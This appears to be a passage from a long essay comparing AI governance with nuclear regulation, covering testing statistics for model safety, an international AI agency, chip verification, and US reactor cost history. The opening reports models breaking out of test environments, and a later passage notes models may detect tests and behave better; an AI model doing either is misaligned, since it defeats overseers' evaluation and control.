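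The division between present and hypothetical harm has become less clear since Khlaaf wrote. Models that break out of test environments are both a present problem and an early form of the loss of control that she considered speculative. These failures don't prove that AI could cause human extinction, but engineers now have real cases to study.

Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist, also reject the critics' account of why reactors are safe. Guerra said in the AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants* that nuclear energy is safe "because we make it safe", and credited licensing and the time engineers spend learning from what goes wrong. In November 2025 Guerra and Khlaaf defended LNT and ALARA, and warned that AI companies' demand for electricity was pushing governments to reconsider both without well-tested replacements. Devanney's point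 about the record of pre-1970 reactors counts against their view.

In 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned that a serious accident could make the public lose trust in AI, as happened with nuclear power. People often call such an event a "Chernobyl moment". If CNAS is right, AI companies have a commercial reason to accept regulation, because one careless developer could ruin the market for all of them. In Italy, for example, people voted against nuclear power in a referendum after the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and by 1990 the country had closed its own plants, even though they had a different design.

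The American record fits less well, because reactor orders had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island. The public also can't learn from an accident alone which rules would have prevented it, so its reaction may produce bad rules. And AI may lose public trust without a major disaster. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll, commissioned by their publication Transformer, that found voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown.

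### Nobody can list the ways a model might fail

Both arguments assume that someone can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Engineers can use probabilistic risk assessment on a reactor because they can study its parts separately. A language model consists of billions of numbers set during training. Researchers can explain some of what these numbers do, but they cannot divide the model into parts with known failure rates.

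That leaves testing the whole model, which takes an enormous number of trials. If a model fails dangerously with probability *p* on each task, it completes *n* independent tasks without a dangerous failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* clean tests a developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a dangerous failure. Even then, a service that handles 100 million tasks a day could fail dangerously up to 100 times a day.

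The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. This assumption fails if people deliberately look for weaknesses, or if the model detects a test and behaves better during it.

People who want more oversight concede much of this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the main requirements in OpenAI's plan for federal rules, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* likewise says that nobody can tell when they have tested a model enough to call it safe. It proposes licensing private verifiers, in the hope that a paying market will attract the money and talent to develop the tests. That might work, but verifiers competing for developers' business would have a reason to be lenient unless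 the government checked their work.

Reactor regulators also acted before they had reliable probabilities. The AEC had licensed dozens of reactors by 1975, when the government published the first full estimate of how often one would fail. The agency relied on wide safety margins, backup systems and strong containment buildings meant to hold radiation in whatever the cause of the accident. AI developers can similarly restrict what a model can access and monitor what it does. In a separate 2024 paper on safety cases, Clymer and colleagues describe this as one possible argument that a model is safe. A simpler argument is that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, but that will stop being true as models improve.

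The parallel has a limit. The designers of a containment building could calculate the heat and pressure it had to withstand, but nobody can predict with the same confidence what a very capable model might do, or which flaw in its restrictions it would find.

Several of the borrowed tools do not require a probability estimate. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, without having to calculate the odds of a meltdown. An AI agency could act the same way against a company that hid an incident or switched off its monitoring. A numerical risk threshold does require an estimate, and if nobody can produce one, the regulator must either accept weak evidence or refuse every model, which is the outcome Barnett fears. Someone who shares Scott Alexander's view of the danger might accept refusal for the most powerful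 models, but should then argue openly for a ban.

### An IAEA for AI

National rules do not bind developers abroad. In the post *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced AI. The international authority they proposed would inspect systems above a certain level of capability or compute, require audits, test the systems against safety standards and restrict how companies deploy them. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed a similar agency. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also held up the IAEA as a guide in 2025, when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer (AI Frontiers, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, 2025).

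The OpenAI proposal goes well beyond the IAEA's safeguards. An authority that tested AI models and restricted their use would be more like an international NRC, a kind of body that governments have never agreed to create for reactors.

Nuclear specialists were among the first to object. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) stressed how different the two fields are. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) granted that safeguards give confidence about nuclear material, but doubted that the system suits AI. Safeguards work because nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce and can be weighed. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and that amount changes little over time.

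AI has no such ingredient. Anyone with access to a finished model can copy it in minutes, and the original is unchanged. An inspector cannot tell from the size of a model's file what the model can do. As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so any fixed limit on compute becomes less useful each year.

The IAEA also has little power over a government that refuses to cooperate. In 2011 it concluded that a building in Syria that Israel had bombed in 2007 was very likely a secret reactor. Its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. The board first reported Iran in 2006, and sanctions followed, but Iran kept enriching uranium. In June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and within weeks Iran had suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

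Advocates reply, as Altman did in the Senate, that the most advanced AI still depends on scarce chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of these chips, which need large buildings and a lot of electricity. A register could track each chip from the factory to the data centre.

Chips are easier to count than software, but governments do not yet track them well. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) cited Nvidia's repeated circumvention of American export controls as a sign of the strong incentive to find loopholes. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether its chips had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia sent there. A chip register would need inspectors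 who could verify companies' counts independently.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, responded to the point about enforcement in June 2025 by arguing that an agency that establishes facts is useful even if it cannot punish anyone. The 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme partly supports his argument. It depended on IAEA inspectors to verify Iran's uranium stocks, and they repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. Their verification helped make the agreement possible, but it did not stop the United States from leaving in 2018.

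Some safeguards techniques would transfer directly to chips. Inspectors already use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved nuclear material, and they could do the same with racks of chips. They also check long inventories by random sampling. If 1% of the chips on a country's list were missing, a random check of 300 listed chips would find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time.

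Sampling chips from a declared list cannot detect chips that were left off it. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked the material it had declared, so the IAEA later asked countries for wider access. Inspectors now also wipe surfaces for uranium particles, which can reveal hidden nuclear work. Training a model leaves no such particles, but a large data centre gives off heat and draws power, which other countries may be able to detect.

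Inspectors would also have to find out what the declared chips were doing, and nuclear safeguards offer less help with that. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check the snapshots against the developer's records of the training run. In a 2025 report on verifying international AI agreements, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They think states could eventually use these methods to verify rules on large-scale AI, but nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices.

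Governments would also need a reason to let inspectors in. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich notes in the Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that it took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the first international nuclear authority. Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for the IAEA offered to share civilian nuclear technology as well as to limit the spread of weapons, and it also legitimised the technology despite its risks. Countries that accepted inspections could expect help with reactors and medical isotopes. An AI agency might offer access to chips or advanced models, but owners may be less willing to share their models as they become more capable.

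## Did regulation make nuclear power expensive, and did it make it safe?

### Costs rose before the NRC existed

American reactor costs began rising around 1970, years before the accident at Three Mile Island. The regulator was then the AEC, which many people thought too friendly to the industry. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but four in 1975, the year the NRC began work.

Utilities had mostly stopped ordering reactors before the new NRC had done much, so Andreessen's version, in which the agency set out to stop reactors, gets the order wrong. Orders also collapsed before Three Mile Island, so defenders of regulation can't blame this on public fear after the accident. The AEC's set of regulatory guides kept growing under the NRC. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) cites a count by the energy analyst Charles Komanoff that reached 143 in 1978.

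Utilities also had reasons to stop ordering nuclear plants that were unrelated to safety rules. Until 1973, American electricity demand grew by about 7% a year, fast enough to double every ten years. Growth then fell to between 2% and 3%, and at 2.5% doubling takes 28 years. Companies that had planned for the old rate no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered.

Borrowing became more expensive too. The prime rate, which banks charge their safest corporate customers, reached 12% in 1974 and passed 20% in 1980. High interest rates add more to the cost of reactors than to that of most power plants, because the owner spends so much before selling any electricity. If a builder spends evenly over six years and borrows at 5%, interest adds about 16% to the cost. Over 11 years at 8%, it adds about 57%. A new safety rule that delays construction therefore adds more to the cost when interest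 rates are high, and it is hard to say how much of the increase is due to the rule and how much to the rates.

### What happened to the budget at Sequoyah

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, planned in 1968 to build its two-reactor Sequoyah plant for $300 million. By 1981 the cost had reached $1.7 billion, and the plant had gone through 23 documented changes. Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission treat Sequoyah as a clear case of rules driving up costs.

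General inflation explains about a third of the $1.4 billion increase. Consumer prices rose to about 2.6 times their 1968 level by 1981, so $300 million in 1968 was worth roughly $780 million in 1981. That accounts for $480 million of the increase and leaves about $920 million. This calculation overstates the effect of inflation, because TVA spent much of the money in the early and middle 1970s, when prices were lower. The cost therefore at least doubled in real terms.

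The remaining $920 million includes the cost of the 23 changes, more than a decade of interest, construction wages and material costs that rose faster than other prices, and mismanagement. A count of changes doesn't show how much each one cost. If the changes caused half of the $920 million, they would account for about a third of the total increase. Sequoyah is good evidence that changes during construction were common, but it can't show that they were the main reason for the cost.

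### What the cost studies measured

In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published the most widely cited data on reactor costs. They compared overnight costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it were built all at once, with no interest. American reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident and completed later had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build. High interest rates can't directly explain the difference in cost, since the measure excludes interest.

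Nordhaus returned to these data in 2024 in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, after journalists had cited them to argue that regulation was not the main problem. He thinks costs rose in two steps rather than gradually. The first followed the 1971 Calvert Cliffs ruling, after which licensing stopped for two years and the AEC rewrote its requirements, even for plants it had already licensed. Reactors completed under the new rules took more than two years longer and cost about 25% more. The second followed Three Mile Island, when the NRC paused licensing and imposed hundreds of new requirements.

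The figure of 2.8 probably overstates the effect of the post-accident rules. A well-run project begun in 1970 would have finished before March 1979, but a badly run one might not have, so the later group contains more troubled projects. Some utilities also slowed construction because demand had weakened, but they still needed managers and engineers on site. Nordhaus accepts that costs had several causes, including inflation, a lack of standard designs, and monopoly utilities with little reason to limit costs.

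*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the rise in the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant between 1976 and 1987. The Department of Energy's accounts divide the plant's cost into 61 items, and the paper gives each item's share of the increase. Indirect costs, which cover engineering, supervision and administration rather than materials, equipment and installation labour, made up 72% of it.

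Across 107 American reactors, overnight cost slightly more than doubled each time the country's total capacity doubled, contrary to the common belief that reactors get cheaper with practice. Repeating a design didn't lower costs either. In three of the four most common designs, the first plant built was the cheapest.

To look for causes, the same researchers modelled the cost of one structure, the containment building, from 1976 to 2017. They attributed about 30% of its cost increase to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting work on site. Regulation's share could be higher, because they counted the slowdown from the NRC's quality-assurance rules under research and development. The 30% figure also may not apply to the rest of the plant, since the direct cost of the containment was only 3% to 4% of the total in 1976 and 1987. Most of the containment's cost increase came after 1987,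 when Westinghouse adopted a new design with a steel shell five times as thick.

### Why the 72% does not settle the dispute

The 72% shows what kind of work the money paid for, but not why the work was necessary. If the NRC changes its fire rules halfway through a project, engineers redraw the cable routes, inspectors check the new work, and managers reschedule the crews. Most of that spending is indirect. If the utility starts pouring concrete before its engineers have finished the drawings, the same people do much the same work and accountants record it under the same headings, even though the utility caused it rather than the regulator.

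In 1988, the people who compiled the accounts blamed the spread of safety rules and standards, owners' reactions to them, constantly changing designs, engineering that was not far enough ahead of construction, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. Most of these causes trace back to regulation in some way. But Eash-Gates and colleagues also cite a survey of workers in which crews were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of poor management and scheduling. Missing materials and tools accounted for 27% of the unproductive time.

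In 1982 John Crowley and Jerry Griffith reported on visits to plants and conversations with utility staff, engineers and consultants. They blamed rising costs on the adversarial, legalistic way NRC and industry staff dealt with one another. Both sides wanted decisions that would survive a court challenge, so they chose complicated analyses over simple ones and copied expensive precedents rather than risk arguing for something new. Devanney quotes Crowley and Griffith at length to support his view that regulation can multiply costs, but they wrote that the increases "are not caused directly by the regulations".

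This supports Devanney's point about incentives more than his point about ALARA, because the problem they describe is legal proof rather than radiation doses. It is also mostly the industry's account. Devanney says that plant costs rose by a factor of 13 in real terms between 1972 and 1983, compared with 2.8 in the 2016 data. His figure probably compares a cheap early plant with an expensive late one, whereas the 2016 figure compares typical plants.

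Brian Potter, who writes about the construction industry, compiled much of this evidence in 2022. He found that between 1976 and 1988 labour costs rose by nearly 19% a year, against about 8% for materials, and that a growing share went to engineers, supervisors and inspectors. He considers changes to safety rules a major cause, partly because they forced crews to redo finished work. His account fits the evidence better than the claim that regulation had no effect on costs, or that it raised them only by requiring more steel and concrete.

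*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) is the newest attempt to divide the blame. It models two versions of a plant opening in 1987. Before interest, the typical version cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months, while the better-run version cost $1.46 billion and took 72 months. The model attributes 40.6% of the extra cost, including interest, to design and management, 26.1% to construction subcontractors, 22.2% to the regulator and 11.2% to equipment suppliers.

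Those shares depend heavily on assumptions. The researchers assume, for example, that the regulator caused all the rework from incomplete designs. If they assume less competent subcontractors, the subcontractors' share rises from 26.1% to 38.2%. The model also can't show how much regulation cost overall, because both plants faced the same NRC. It does show how much management could matter under the same rules, since the typical plant cost about 74% more than the better-run one.

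### South Korea and China

South Korea is the best counterexample to the claim that strict regulation alone made reactors expensive. Its first commercial reactor, begun in 1972 to an American design, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars. By 1997 the cost had fallen to $1,690, and larger reactors begun between 2008 and 2013 cost between $1,762 and $2,061. The country had largely modelled its safety rules on the American ones, but from 1984 a state-owned company built the same basic design repeatedly, and its engineers rarely had to redesign a plant during construction.

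Chinese costs fell further, from about $5,180 per kilowatt for a plant begun in 1987 to about $1,300 for the latest design, according to a 2025 dataset that Pielke uses. The researchers who compiled it attribute most of the drop to Chinese-made parts, which cost about half as much as imported ones, a saving that has little to do with safety rules.

Pielke concludes that policy choices caused the American increase. That is plausible, but these comparisons don't separate the effect of regulation from the effects of cheap labour, state finance and an experienced workforce. Eash-Gates and colleagues also warn that outsiders have verified few of the cost figures from either country. In South Korea, investigators discovered in 2012 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, which delayed several plants. Some of the country's earlier savings may have come from skipped checks.

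The United States has since tried building with fewer mid-construction rule changes, but this was not enough to make the two new reactors at Vogtle cheap. They had combined licences and a design the NRC had approved in advance, yet they cost about $35 billion. Without financing costs, that was about $10,800 per kilowatt in 2023 dollars. The Department of Energy blamed incomplete engineering, late and faulty components and an inexperienced workforce. Regulation may have contributed indirectly by helping to cause the 30-year period when hardly anyone started a reactor, which left few people with experience building them.

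### Three Mile Island and the changes that followed

The accident at Three Mile Island wrecked a reactor that had been in commercial service for only three months. The containment building kept in nearly all the radiation. About two million people within 50 miles received an average dose of about 0.02 millisieverts, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Even under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which assumes that any dose of radiation raises cancer risk, that implies only about four extra cancers, too few to detect.

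President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its members concluded in October 1979 that the equipment was good enough to keep the accident minor if people had not made mistakes. They blamed poor training and confusing control rooms, and criticised the NRC for concentrating on large equipment failures while neglecting operators and the lessons of smaller incidents. They also warned that rules as numerous and complicated as the NRC's could make plants less safe, because people came to equate compliance with safety. Crowley and Griffith made a similar complaint three years later.

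After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required better control rooms, more simulator training, an engineer to advise each shift and detailed emergency plans. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the accident for President Carter, had wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners, but Carter kept the five and gave the chairman more power.

The industry also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. INPO sends teams of engineers, many on loan from other plants, to inspect each site about every two years. It grades the plants and gives the results privately to their chief executives, who learn how their plants compare with others. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

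Plants improved greatly over the next two decades. In 1980 the average reactor produced less than 60% of the electricity it would have made running at full power all year. Since about 2000 the figure has been around 90%. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s.

### How much credit the regulator deserves

No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but that record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because it could be luck. The country's reactors have run for roughly 4,600 reactor-years since then. At Devanney's worldwide rate of one damaged core per 3,000 reactor-years, the chance of no core damage in that time is about 22%.

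The fall in emergency shutdowns is better evidence, because shutdowns happen often enough to measure. But the NRC, INPO and the owners all changed their practices at about the same time. Owners also had a financial reason to improve, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. The economist Catherine Hausman studied plants that utilities sold to companies that had to compete for customers, and found in 2014 that safety did not get worse and may have improved. The profit motive can evidently support safety, at least when a regulator is watching. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, argued that its inspectors had influence partly because plant managers knew the NRC could step in.

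Regulation most clearly improved safety by requiring strong containment buildings. American regulators imposed this requirement before costs rose sharply, and it protected people around Three Mile Island. Later rules on training and emergency planning addressed faults that had caused the accident. It is much harder to show whether the hundreds of other requirements from the 1970s and 1980s made plants safer.

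Any gain in safety has to be weighed against the harm from the coal and gas people burned instead. Peter Lang, an Australian researcher, estimated in 2017 that cheaper and more widespread nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths worldwide between 1976 and 2015. This upper estimate is very generous because Lang assumed that the early fall in reactor costs would have continued for decades, leaving nuclear power at about a tenth of its present cost. He also included every cause of the slowdown, not just regulation.

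Sequoyah provides smaller but firmer evidence. TVA shut Sequoyah and the Browns Ferry plant in 1985 because of safety concerns, and ran its coal plants harder to replace the electricity. The economist Edson Severnini (2017) found that air pollution rose near those coal plants and that babies born in the most affected places weighed less. His study shows that the caution did harm, but not that TVA made the wrong choice, because he did not estimate how many lives the shutdown may have saved by preventing a nuclear accident.

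### The rewrite of the NRC's rules

The United States is now testing what happens when a government loosens nuclear regulation. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) 18 months to finish what the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* describes as a complete revision of its rules. In March 2026 officials still expected to meet the November 23 deadline, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). That deadline has passed with the most important rules unfinished. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) puts the rule for very small reactors in January 2027 and the rules for environmental reviews and the main licensing process in February.

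The NRC has finished several narrower changes. One rule lets applicants use test data from reactors that the energy and defence departments have sponsored, though applicants must still prove that their own design meets the NRC's requirements. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026) calls this the first major change to reactor rules under the order. A second rule lets disputed hearings begin while staff are still reviewing an application. The NRC aims to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

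Under a third change, the outside safety committee, whose warnings about Fermi 1 the AEC once withheld, would no longer automatically review applications to extend the lives of existing reactors. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, tells investors that this removes a bottleneck for 85 renewals. But the NRC estimates that it would save 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel per renewal. At $300 an hour, that comes to about $50,000, a trivial sum for a reactor owner, though a shorter wait could be worth more. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless serious objections force the NRC to withdraw it.

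We can learn little about construction costs from early approvals. Power Magazine lists 18 licence renewals in the order's first year and permission to restart the closed Palisades plant in Michigan, all for existing reactors. In March 2026 the NRC also gave TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, a permit to build a new type of reactor in Wyoming. But TerraPower had applied in 2024, before the order, and Congress told the NRC to speed up that same year in the ADVANCE Act, so faster licensing was already under way.

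The political argument is mostly about the NRC's independence. *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, accused the White House of compromising the NRC by requiring it to submit rule changes for approval. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, denied this and said the agency would take longer than its 18-month target for new reactors if safety required it. In the *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, Judi Greenwald, president of the pro-nuclear Nuclear Innovation Alliance, asks the NRC to be more open by publishing commissioners' votes and the recommendations they receive from staff.

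AI companies' demand for electricity partly explains the hurry. In the AI Now Institute's report *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf defend LNT and ALARA and warn that regulators are losing their independence. They object that the public would bear more radiation risk, with no clear benefit in return, so that private companies could run data centres. AI companies are also investing in the nuclear firms they hope to buy power from, which could pressure those firms to move before they are ready. Guerra and Khlaaf also warn against using language models to draft licensing documents, because engineers come to understand a plant by writing its safety argument, and a small error could have serious consequences.

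AI is one of the motives for the executive order, which names the AI industry as a user of nuclear power. But that doesn't make the criticisms of LNT and ALARA wrong. Critics attacked both long before data centres needed so much electricity, and the NRC itself now accepts part of their case.

Their point about timing is harder to answer. AI companies want between 5 and 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and can take ten to twenty years to develop. The first of the new Vogtle reactors took about ten years to build. If a company applied for a licence today, got it in 18 months and then built at the same speed, its reactor would open in 2038.
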